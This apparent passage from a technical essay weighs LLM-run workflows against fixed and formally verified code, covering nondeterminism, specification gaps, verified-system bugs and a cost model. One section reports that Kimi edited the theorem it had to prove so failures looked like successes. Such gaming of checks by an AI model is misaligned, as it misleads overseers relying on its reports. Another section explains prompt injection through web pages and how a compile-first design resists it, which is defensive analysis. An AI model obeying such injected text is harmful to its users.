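One of their workflows diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. It takes a snapshot of the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so the code takes the snapshot only after the server has stopped handling customers' requests. Snapshots of live servers fell from about six a quarter to none after this rule was introduced. The workflow calls a model only twice per incident, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a repair, and an engineer reviews the resulting report. The time from alert to reviewed report fell from about 30 minutes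 to five.

In the Alibaba workflow, an expert takes responsibility for the control flow, while in Compiled AI a model writes it from a person's specification. This difference is clearer than the one Trooskens and colleagues draw, that the Alibaba workflow keeps a model in every step's decision. In practice, that workflow makes only two model calls, and their compiled invoice reader also calls a model to extract each invoice's fields.

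Qiu and colleagues tested their design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips that must meet the traveller's requests and follow common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, 35.56% of the design's plans met every request and rule. ATLAS, a team of agents from Google, reached 18.00% with the same model.

To test whether the expert's code did better only because it contained more knowledge of the rules, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and compared them on 100 tasks, using a score that gives credit for partly correct plans. ATLAS scored 24.50 and the fixed workflow 37.20. The workflow did better partly because it deletes each restaurant from the list once the traveller has eaten there, so the model can't choose it again, whereas an agent with the rule in its prompt can still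 break it.

The results are less impressive on explicit requests, such as a budget limit, which the workflow's code handled less thoroughly. The workflow broke 336 of these, against 265 for ATLAS. The paper's count of only 11 common-sense violations in 1,000 plans is also hard to accept, because its own pass rates imply that almost half the plans broke at least one common-sense rule. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lead over ATLAS shrank to five points, so better models may leave less for the workflow to fix.

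*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that better models will never remove the need for fixed control flow. Suppose an agent has to fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. If the model runs the loop, it may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early. A loop in ordinary code fetches each page once. The chance of a mistake grows with every decision the model makes, so even a model that gets each decision right 99.9% of the time would make a mistake in about one in 20 runs of 50 decisions.

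This is a strong argument for writing simple loops as code. It is weaker for long tasks in general, because agents often notice and correct their mistakes, so their errors do not simply multiply. A fixed loop that implements the wrong procedure will also repeat that mistake on every run.

Their design leaves more decisions to the model than Alibaba's does. A program can have the model choose the next stage and branch on the answer, and functions can call other functions as needed. The program still sets the possible choices and the maximum number of steps. Each model call receives only the tasks that led to it and short summaries of finished work, so its input doesn't keep growing as the job goes on.

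On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, an agent built this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model running its own loop completed 72.1% within 100 steps. The comparison covers only the three OSWorld areas that Qi and colleagues designed their agent for, and they took the other systems' results from a public leaderboard. Both groups concede that agents are better for open-ended tasks with no known structure.

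### Tasks whose steps depend on what the program finds

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a system in which a model writes a complete program for each request before it sees any live web page. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, while an agent that had the same website functions but chose each step as it went completed 66.7%. Baya's lead ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 11 of the 627 programs examined called a model while they ran.

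Writing the program first also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page. These attacks steered the step-by-step agent in 16.2% of trials and never steered Baya, because text on a page can't add steps to a finished program. The text can still affect the result. For example, a seller's fake review might lead a model to recommend the wrong headphones, and Baya isn't designed to prevent that.

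Baya costs about twice as much per task as the step-by-step agent and takes 3.8 times as long, so on cost and speed it makes sense only for programs that people will reuse. People also had to describe each website's functions by hand, including those available only through its pages.

The method can't handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the steps are in the email. After reading the email, a program could ask the user to approve a new plan. If it followed the email's instructions without that approval, anyone who could forge a message from the boss could choose the steps.

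## Whether randomness or the lack of a guarantee is the problem

Trail of Bits says that people who compare LLMs with compilers overlook that only compilers are deterministic. A model asked twice to "add error handling" may write exception handlers the first time and logging the second. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* also rejects the comparison, but calls determinism completely irrelevant to it. The disagreement matters in practice because if randomness were the problem, engineers could solve it by making models repeatable, which they have partly learned to do.

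### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Most of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate, because the sampling step draws tokens at random unless the temperature is zero. One different token can change everything after it. Fixing the seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, makes the draws repeat.

But users got different answers even at temperature zero. The usual explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers on many cores at once, in whatever order the cores finish. The order can change the total because the GPU rounds after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with four numbers and their negatives. Their true sum is zero, but adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals.

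Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, showed that this explanation is incomplete. Repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU gave identical results, and the operations that produce a token do not normally depend on which core finishes first. Outputs vary because the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together, changes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a request is alone, two processors share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, each processor has enough work to handle whole requests, so one processor computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the processors round each result to three significant digits. The first order gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The second gives 1000, because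 each time a 4 is added, the result is 1004, which rounds back to 1000. The server is deterministic, but its result depends on other people's requests, which a user can't see or control.

Such differences change the text only when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

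Batch size isn't the only cause of varying answers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that a default component on Nvidia's H100 GPU produced different answers even when a request ran alone. The variation stopped when they turned that component off.

### Making a model repeatable

Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers, so that each sum follows the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels (small GPU programs), all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement.

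Other developers adopted the idea quickly. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The average slowdown was 34%, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, for the rival program vLLM. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model.

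The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11, and total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Newer methods reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, replays each stretch under fixed conditions, and goes back whenever a token comes out differently. *BlockLock* fixes the shape of the batch and runs more than twice as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode.

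These modes are also less complete than their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that a server may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse earlier work. They compared a model's scores for possible next tokens when only such details changed. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with one Llama model, but with one Gemma model it failed all 90 comparisons that involved splitting the prompt.

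Qin and colleagues then built their own system, which passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a machine-checked proof of determinism. The proof covers a fixed model and configuration, so a new model or a different GPU can still change the answers. They also state that a system could meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong tokens every time.

### Variation in generated code

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) measured how much generated code varies at temperature zero. The task was to write a priority queue, a data structure that always returns its smallest item first. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote identical programs every time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six versions of a Rust program in ten runs, but they differed only in things like variable names and comments, and all six passed all 28 tests.

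Mistral Medium never wrote the same program twice in 50 runs. Every Python version still passed its tests. In Rust, only 31 of the 50 versions compiled, and those passed their tests. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, was about 94% repeatable, but its Rust was invalid. Jacopin concludes that repeatability and quality are separate matters. One programming task is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that either can occur without the other.

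### Adding one to an integer

Trail of Bits's own example, in which three models gave the same Python translation of a C function, is awkward for the view that randomness is the problem. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and this was the function:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The Python version also returns `n + 1`, and it matches the C version until n reaches 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit signed integer. Python then returns 2,147,483,648, but the result in C is undefined, so the compiled program might wrap around to −2,147,483,648, crash, or do something else.

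Leroy's definition permits this. But if other code relies on the wrapping, the translation breaks the program, and the agreement of three models doesn't reveal the problem.

In C, adding 1 to the 32-bit unsigned integer 4,294,967,295 gives 0, so a faithful Python translation of `n + 1` has to compute `(n + 1) % 2**32`. A model that left out the remainder operation would produce a wrong translation, even if it produced the same one every time.

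### A compiler that picks registers at random

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* imagines a compiler that chooses registers at random. It would produce a different file on almost every run, and its users would have no reason to care. Write r for the compiler's random choices. The compiler is deterministic if

$$\forall S, r, r':\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S,r) = \mathrm{Comp}(S,r'),$$

and Leroy's condition for a verified compiler becomes

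$$\forall S, r, C:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S,r) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \Rightarrow S \approx C.$$

The imaginary compiler fails the first condition but can still meet the second. A model run at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels can meet the first, but nobody has proved that it meets the second. If S is an English prompt, nobody can state the second condition precisely, because $S \approx C$ requires S to have an exact meaning.

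Real compilers' output can vary too. Building a C program twice gives two different files if it uses the standard `__TIME__` macro, which inserts the time of compilation. Haldar points out that some language runtimes select which code to optimise while a program runs, based on how people use it. Undefined behaviour can even change a program's results. For a signed integer n, a C compiler may replace the test `n + 1 > n` with "true", but with optimisation turned off, the same compiler may wrap the sum and get "false" for the largest n.

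The C standard allows both answers, and a programmer can look this up and avoid the overflow. Java's specification is 892 pages long, and if a Java program behaves differently from what it specifies, the toolchain has a bug that someone can fix. Prompts have no such specification. The variation in compilers is therefore a good reply to anyone who objects to randomness itself, but it doesn't show that models offer the same guarantees as compilers.

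### What a prompt leaves open

Keles imagines a model that never makes things up. Someone who asks it for "a note-taking app" could still get any of a vast number of reasonable programs, because the model would have to choose how to store the notes, what to do when saving fails and who may read them. Programmers have always given up some control to their tools. A C programmer who requests memory doesn't choose its location, but knows that the request will either provide a block at least as large as requested or visibly fail. Someone who prompts a model gives up much more control and gets no comparable guarantee.

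*The Specification Spectrum* replies that programming has always been like this. People use libraries after reading a short description and a few function signatures, and guess the rest. Keles agrees that vague requirements are old, but thinks models make them more dangerous. Someone who writes a program by hand has to face many of the open questions, while someone who prompts a model may never notice that its output has settled them.

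*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that vague wording causes variation. The researchers reworded clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous. For example, "remove duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could mean keeping one copy of each number, or keeping only 1, 3 and 5. They had each model answer five times and counted how often two of its programs gave different test results. On one set of tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Both models are old, and their programs sometimes gave different results even when the wording was clear.

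Current models' results still vary between attempts at the same hard task. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins. Two attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same task differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and two by Claude Opus 5.5 by 16.0. With guidance about the circuit's function, the gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points. But the same guidance widened the gaps for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so guidance doesn't always make a model more consistent.

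The argument from underspecification is stronger than the argument from randomness, because it would still apply to a perfectly repeatable model. But it doesn't cover every case. The unsigned version of the C function specifies its result exactly, and a model could still get it wrong. The problem there is the lack of a guarantee that the model follows the specification.

### Benefits of repeatable output

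Repeatability is still worth having in some places, most clearly in debugging. Suppose a fault appears at random in 5% of runs. If a developer makes a change that does nothing, there is still a 36% chance that the next 20 runs will all be clean, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault appears every time on a known input, one run shows whether the change fixed that case.

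Regression tests benefit from determinism too. A team can save a deterministic program's output and compare it with the output of a later run, and any difference means that something in the system has changed. The program's answers are also safe to cache, since it would give the same answer if it ran again.

Auditors may need to rerun a decision. In *BlockLock*'s tests, a model wrote a different function call for two of 188 requests when only the other requests in the batch changed. An auditor who reran one of those requests might see an agent take a different action from the one that caused a complaint. A log would show the original action, but the auditor couldn't use the rerun to test what would have happened with a different input.

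Much of this matters only when a pipeline calls a model at run time. Once a team has saved a program that a model wrote, the program is ordinary code, and it doesn't matter that the model might have written a different one. It does matter if the team keeps only the prompt and regenerates the code for every build. If that team had used Mistral Medium to write Rust, about four in ten of its builds would have been broken.

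### Costs of repeatable output

A deterministic program repeats its bugs on every input they affect. Suppose one system is wrong on a random 1% of runs, and another is always wrong on the same 1% of inputs. Running the first system three times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate to about 0.03%, if the errors are independent. Doing the same with the second leaves its error rate at 1%, and customers who submit the affected inputs get a wrong answer every time.

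Models fall somewhere in between. Claude failed eight of Kodetzki's tasks in all ten runs, so voting would not have helped on those tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), the older model o4-mini judged whether pairs of programs in different languages did the same thing, assessing each pair three times. It contradicted itself on 162 of 900 pairs. Voting can correct some of the errors that vary between runs, but not those the model makes consistently.

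Disagreement between runs is also useful as a warning that a result may be unreliable. *Functional Entropy* (2026) describes sampling several programs for one prompt, grouping those that behave alike, and using the spread across groups to predict whether the code is correct. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, and recommends running an analysis many times. An analyst who fixed the seed and ran the analysis once would get a stable answer but wouldn't see that another run might contradict it.

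Attackers benefit from predictable programs too. If a sorting program always splits a list at its first element, anyone can make it extremely slow by sending it a list that is already sorted. Randomised quicksort picks the element at random, so an attacker who can't predict the choice can't prepare such a list in advance.

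## What a proof of correctness leaves out

If the guarantee matters more than repeatability, engineers need to know how much it covers. A verified program can still fail its users if the specification is wrong or too weak, if the failure happens in code the proof didn't cover, or if the trusted base has a fault.

### The lean-zip case

Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote a version of the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, is

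$$\forall d, \ell:\quad |d| < 2^{30}\ \text{bytes} \Rightarrow \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell)) = \mathrm{OK}(d).$$

Compressing less than a gigabyte of data, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

That property is useful, but it does not cover larger files. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so on its own it doesn't show that compression makes anything smaller or that other programs can read the result. It also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send something else. Other theorems cover more of the compression code, such as its checksums, but none covers the archive parser, which reads the headers of a ZIP file and extracts the files inside.

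The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early, then had Claude search for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program about 106 million times, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

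No memory fault was found in the proved code. This is a very good result for a compression library, since the C version of zlib has had memory faults for decades. It is partly due to Lean itself, which, like safe Rust, prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems.

Claude found a bug in the archive parser. A ZIP file's header gives the compressed size of each file inside, and the parser passed this size on without comparing it with the length of the ZIP file. A 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

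The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, because each array needs 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round at $2^{64}$. If a ZIP header gives the largest possible size, $n = 2^{64}-1$, the runtime requests

$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

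bytes. That is one byte too few even for the bookkeeping, and the program then reads the file into this tiny space and overwrites whatever comes after it. The mistake is the same as in the faulty averaging function. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had it, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

Neither bug contradicts a theorem, because none covered the archive parser and the runtime belongs to the trusted base. An attacker could use a ZIP file to trigger the runtime's overflow only because the parser didn't check the size, so proving that the parser checks sizes would have prevented that attack. Other Lean programs that pass an unchecked size to the same runtime function would still have been exposed.

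### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

One library is a small sample. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and follows a protocol that is meant to keep the copies consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

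| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's code treated a single network read as a client's whole request, but networks can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old saved copy of the data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data.

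One of the 11 bugs is harder to blame on unproved code. It occurred in a function that Verdi's developers had generated from code they had proved correct. The function called itself once for each entry in a list, so when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory available for nested calls and crashed. Its logic was right, but the proof did not cover memory use.

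The worst bug in the tools was in the program that built IronFleet. It stopped reading the verifier's output at the summary, so it missed a later message that the underlying prover had crashed. The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. IronFleet's tools could therefore report that any program had passed verification, including one that asserted something false.

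IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so without a check for duplicates, one request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet did check for duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers agreed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove "linearizability", a standard guarantee for such systems, which they understood not to include carrying out requests only once. Experts can disagree about what the term covers, so users should read the theorem itself and not rely on its name.

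The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes. In Csmith's tests of CompCert, wrong code likewise came from the parts that had no proof.

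Testers can also use this pattern to decide where to look. A set of tests that concentrated on the specifications, connecting code and supporting scripts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, and these parts usually came to only a few hundred lines.

### A wrong sorting function with a valid proof

A full sorting specification must require the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. For an input list a and an output list b, someone might write this as

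$$(\forall i<j:\ b_i \le b_j)\ \wedge\ (\forall x:\ x \in b \iff x \in a).$$

Suppose a specification for sorting a list a into a list b requires that b be in order and that a number x occur in b if and only if it occurs in a. A function that sorts the list and drops duplicates meets this specification. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3. If the numbers were payments, the total would have fallen from 7 to 4. A model could prove that the function meets the specification, and a proof checker would be right to accept the proof. The second condition should instead require each x to occur in b exactly as often as in a.

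Theorems about production code can be easy to satisfy. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems about a function in Plonky3, a toolkit for cryptographic proofs. The function decides how far to shrink a problem in each round. An AI prover showed that the answer never exceeds a set maximum and never overshoots the target size. A function that always returned zero would satisfy both theorems without shrinking anything. The theorem about overshooting also covers only the case in which no further input is due to join before the target. The paper presents the theorems as necessary limits, not a full specification, but someone who heard only that the function had been "verified" might expect more.

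In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) doubts that a better programming language can do much about mistaken specifications, because what people want from a program usually depends on the world outside it.

### When a model writes the specification

Models can write specifications as well as code and proofs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, measured how well they do it on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The model writes its own specification P without seeing the reference Q, then has to prove that exactly the same programs satisfy both:

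$$\forall f:\quad (\forall x:\ P(f,x)) \iff (\forall x:\ Q(f,x)).$$

The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6, had two attempts at every problem and a third at those it had not yet settled. In the third it could submit up to four specifications. These are its combined results:

| Problems | Arguably valid specification | Passed the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
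| The 80 with sound references | 78 (97.5%) | 65 (81.3%) |

Most of the gap on the full set came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the human-written references and a faulty helper function in one more problem. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. A correct specification cannot be equivalent to a wrong one, so Claude usually failed these problems no matter how good its work was.

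The remaining gap, between 97.5% and 81.3%, comes from 13 problems whose English descriptions have more than one defensible reading. In two of them, the reference specification allowed the results in any order, while Claude's required the original order. Asking Claude to write down every reasonable reading helped with only a few problems. A more capable prover would not close this gap, because the two specifications differ and somebody has to say which one they meant.

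The 98.8% is less certain than the 81.3% because it depends on Claude's judgement of which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected that judgement. The 81.3% depends on machine-checked proofs, but the equivalence test can also go wrong. If no program can satisfy P and no program can satisfy Q, both sides of the formula are false for every f, so the test counts the two specifications as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences, both on problems with known faults.

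People wrote the 80 faulty references, so human authorship doesn't guarantee that a specification is sound. Many of the faults were slips in notation. In 15 problems, the writer put "P and Q" where the meaning required "if P, then Q". In 12, missing brackets changed the meaning. One specification accepted a program that always answers "YES", and another accepted a program that, like the sorting function, drops duplicates.

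Proving a program correct often failed to expose these faults. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the 81 faulty problems and proved that they met the specifications as written. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed many more, because any difference between them had to be explained. Between them, the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, also judged the benchmark to be at fault on 77 of the 81.

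Models sometimes also change the problem they are given. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, so some failed attempts looked like successes. Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text and told Kimi to continue. Any team that lets a model edit a file containing the specification it must meet needs a similar check.

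With these precautions, Claude produced a valid specification, program and proof for 151 of 157 problems (96.2%), excluding four that other faults in the benchmark made impossible. In the original evaluation, older models with much less time and the faulty references solved only one of 161. For small programs like these, getting a proof is no longer the main difficulty.

### Checking a program against plain English

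All of CLEVER's problems at least have a formal reference, but when the only source is an English description, nobody can state a theorem about whether a translation is faithful. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler for written procedures such as a clinic's rules for assigning patients to care programmes. ARTIC produces a workflow in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the information each step receives, while agents carry out the steps. Because there is no theorem to prove, ARTIC uses a model to check the translation.

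Ordinary software first checks that all the information a step needs will exist by the time the step runs. A model then compares the English original with the compiled workflow piece by piece, because a small claim is easier to judge than a whole procedure. The model also works through invented cases twice, once following the English and once following the compiled workflow, and ARTIC looks for differences. In one example, the English required a referral from a qualifying source, but the compiled workflow checked only that a referral existed. An invented case with a referral from a source that did not qualify exposed the mistake because the two versions gave different outcomes.

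Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 tasks from 11 fields of work. Agents running the compiled workflows succeeded 28 percentage points more often than agents following the original text. Without the faithfulness checks, which were done by a model, performance was 16 points lower.

It did not make the translations reliable, though. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of tasks from the original text but only 50% with the compiled workflow. Two other models also scored exactly 50% with it. Xu and colleagues attribute low scores in this field to steps that need judgement, but identical scores from three models suggest that the compiled workflow itself contained an error that the checks had missed. If a model misreads a sentence the same way when compiling the workflow and when checking it, the comparison will find no difference.

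### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

Defenders of proofs can reply that the trusted base can shrink. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) worked with Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They proved their theorem about the finished machine-code file (8,725 instructions) rather than the 6,657 lines of C and assembly source code. If GCC had miscompiled the kernel in a way that broke the theorem, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust GCC or any other program that helped build the file.

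The main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. The proof had to cover the kernel, the shell that reads commands, and the `echo` program, with eight processor cores running at once and the power possibly failing at any moment. The theorem also covers several other commands, including ones that save a file and read it back after a restart.

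The work took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of kernel source, compared with 23 for seL4, although the total includes a new framework and the proofs about user programs. The agents wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

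Researchers verifying the xv6 kernel found 11 bugs in it, including some that could crash it. They also found one in the official formal model of RISC-V processors and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. The proof assumes that the processor model is correct, so a mistake there could have made a valid proof irrelevant to real chips. The proof work exposed this mistake, but it might not have exposed every one. Users must still trust the rest of the model, including the researchers' own descriptions of the disk and of the memory that the cores share. They must also trust Rocq's proof checker.

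Kaashoek and Zeldovich also acknowledge gaps in the theorem. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require the system to print anything, so a computer that froze at startup would satisfy the theorem. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another program's secrets. If a user overwrites the file containing the command reader, the theorem no longer limits the output, even after a restart, though it still protects the kernel's own data.

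Proving the binary also does nothing to strengthen a weak specification, such as Anthropic's no-crash theorems about machine code.

### Testing the specification and checking the proof again

Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If the verifier still accepts the program, either the change was harmless or the specification is missing something. The sorting specification would fail this test on a version that drops duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly changes a program and reruns the verifier. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, but it took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function it changed.

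Researchers also tried to prove something absurd from IronFleet's specification. They combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value. This confirmed that the specification allowed repeated execution, without anyone having to make the program fail.

A specification can also be so strong that no program meets it. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents proved that 12 specifications in the VERINA benchmark were impossible to satisfy. Writing one program and proving that it meets the specification rules out this fault. This check would also have exposed the two empty equivalences that Claude proved on CLEVER.

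No single method catches every error. An earlier project flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications by testing them on generated inputs, while Sosso and colleagues found 80 by comparing specifications. But comparison needs a second specification, and *VERINA* (2025) objects that CLEVER's scoring assumes a sound and complete reference, which real projects don't have. *VERINA* therefore uses tests as well as proofs, because an attempted proof may be inconclusive. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) likewise doesn't take the lack of an equivalence proof as evidence that two specifications differ. A team could still have two people, or two different models, write specifications separately and then ask the customer about each disagreement.

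The usual way to guard against faults in the checker is to check the proof again with an independent program. Lean can export its proofs for this purpose, and a false theorem would get through only if both checkers accepted it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have gone further and moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, so a different system now checks the argument.

A second checker is easy to add, but it covers only a small part of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the core of any verifier. The dangerous faults were in the programs around it, and simple checks can catch some of those. For example, developers can give the tools a false statement before each release and make sure that they reject it. In the lean-zip case, a second checker would also have accepted the proofs, because they were valid, and the runtime would still have allocated 23 bytes.

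## How to choose for a given component

Tests, proofs and fixed code all leave some chance of error, and they cost very different amounts. Much of the disagreement about them comes from people having different examples in mind. Trail of Bits mainly used compilers and authentication modules as examples, while Trooskens and colleagues used insurance requests and invoices. One company's software can contain all of these, so it makes more sense to choose a method for each component than to adopt one rule for everything.

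### Six questions

An engineer can get a long way by asking these questions in order:

1. Can someone state the task exactly? If not, there is nothing to prove, and a model or a person has to do at least part of the work.
2. Does a tool for it already exist? Adopting a tool usually costs far less than building one.
3. How often will the component run? The more runs there are, the less the setup cost matters.
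4. What does an undetected error cost?
5. Can an attacker choose the input? If so, an error rate measured on ordinary inputs means little.
6. How often will the requirement change? Each change can mean new code, new tests and new proofs.

The first questions are whether the task can be specified exactly and whether a verified tool is available, because the answers can rule options out. Estimating the cost of a proof is pointless if nobody can specify the task. The remaining options can then be compared in money, using the number of runs and the cost of an error, though an attacker or a frequently changing requirement can overturn that comparison.

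Many tasks are only partly exact. It helps to split these first, so that fixed code handles the exact steps and a model handles the rest. Trooskens and colleagues would keep agents for tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance.

The harm an error causes depends on what the component is used for, so general benchmark scores can't measure it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that once a system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the harms it might cause, quantify them, and work out how dependable the system has to be.

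### A cost model

Let S be the setup cost, N the number of runs, c the running cost of each run, e the error rate, u the share of errors that nobody detects, and h the harm from each undetected error. The expected total cost is

$$T = S + N\,(c + e\,u\,h).$$

Trooskens and colleagues put the cost of running a million function calls a month at $22,000 for a model and $555 for compiled code, or $0.022 and $0.000555 per call. The table uses those figures and assumes that one error in ten goes undetected. Its setup costs and its error rates of 1% for the model, 0.1% for fixed code and 0.01% for verified code are illustrative.

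| | Setup | Running cost | Undetected errors | Total at $50 harm | Total at $5,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at run time | $0 | $22,000 | 1,000 | $72,000 | $5,022,000 |
| Fixed code | $20,000 | $555 | 100 | $25,555 | $520,555 |
| Verified code | $100,000 | $555 | 10 | $101,055 | $150,555 |

Fixed code is cheapest when an undetected error costs $50, and verified code is cheapest when it costs $5,000. Verified code becomes cheaper than fixed code when an undetected error costs more than about $889. The model is never cheapest over a million runs, because its running cost alone is higher than the setup and running costs of fixed code combined.

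At $50 of harm, the learned model is the cheapest option up to about 301,000 runs. At $5,000 of harm, it is cheapest only up to about 4,400 runs. Fixed code is cheapest from there to about 178,000 runs, and verified code is cheapest after that.

### Cheaper models and cheaper proofs

Trooskens and colleagues assumed prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and they estimate that prices have been falling about tenfold a year. Infrastructure accounts for $500 of the $22,000, so a tenfold fall would reduce the model's running cost to $2,650. At $50 of harm per error, errors would add $50,000, bringing the total to $52,650, about twice that of fixed code. The model would still be more expensive if tokens were free. At the lower token price, it would be cheaper than fixed code only if its error rate fell below about 0.46%.

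When errors do little harm, the choice can depend on the model's price. If an undetected error costs $5, fixed code is cheaper at the old price, with a total cost of $21,055 against $27,000 for the model. After the price falls tenfold, the model is cheaper, with a total cost of $7,650.

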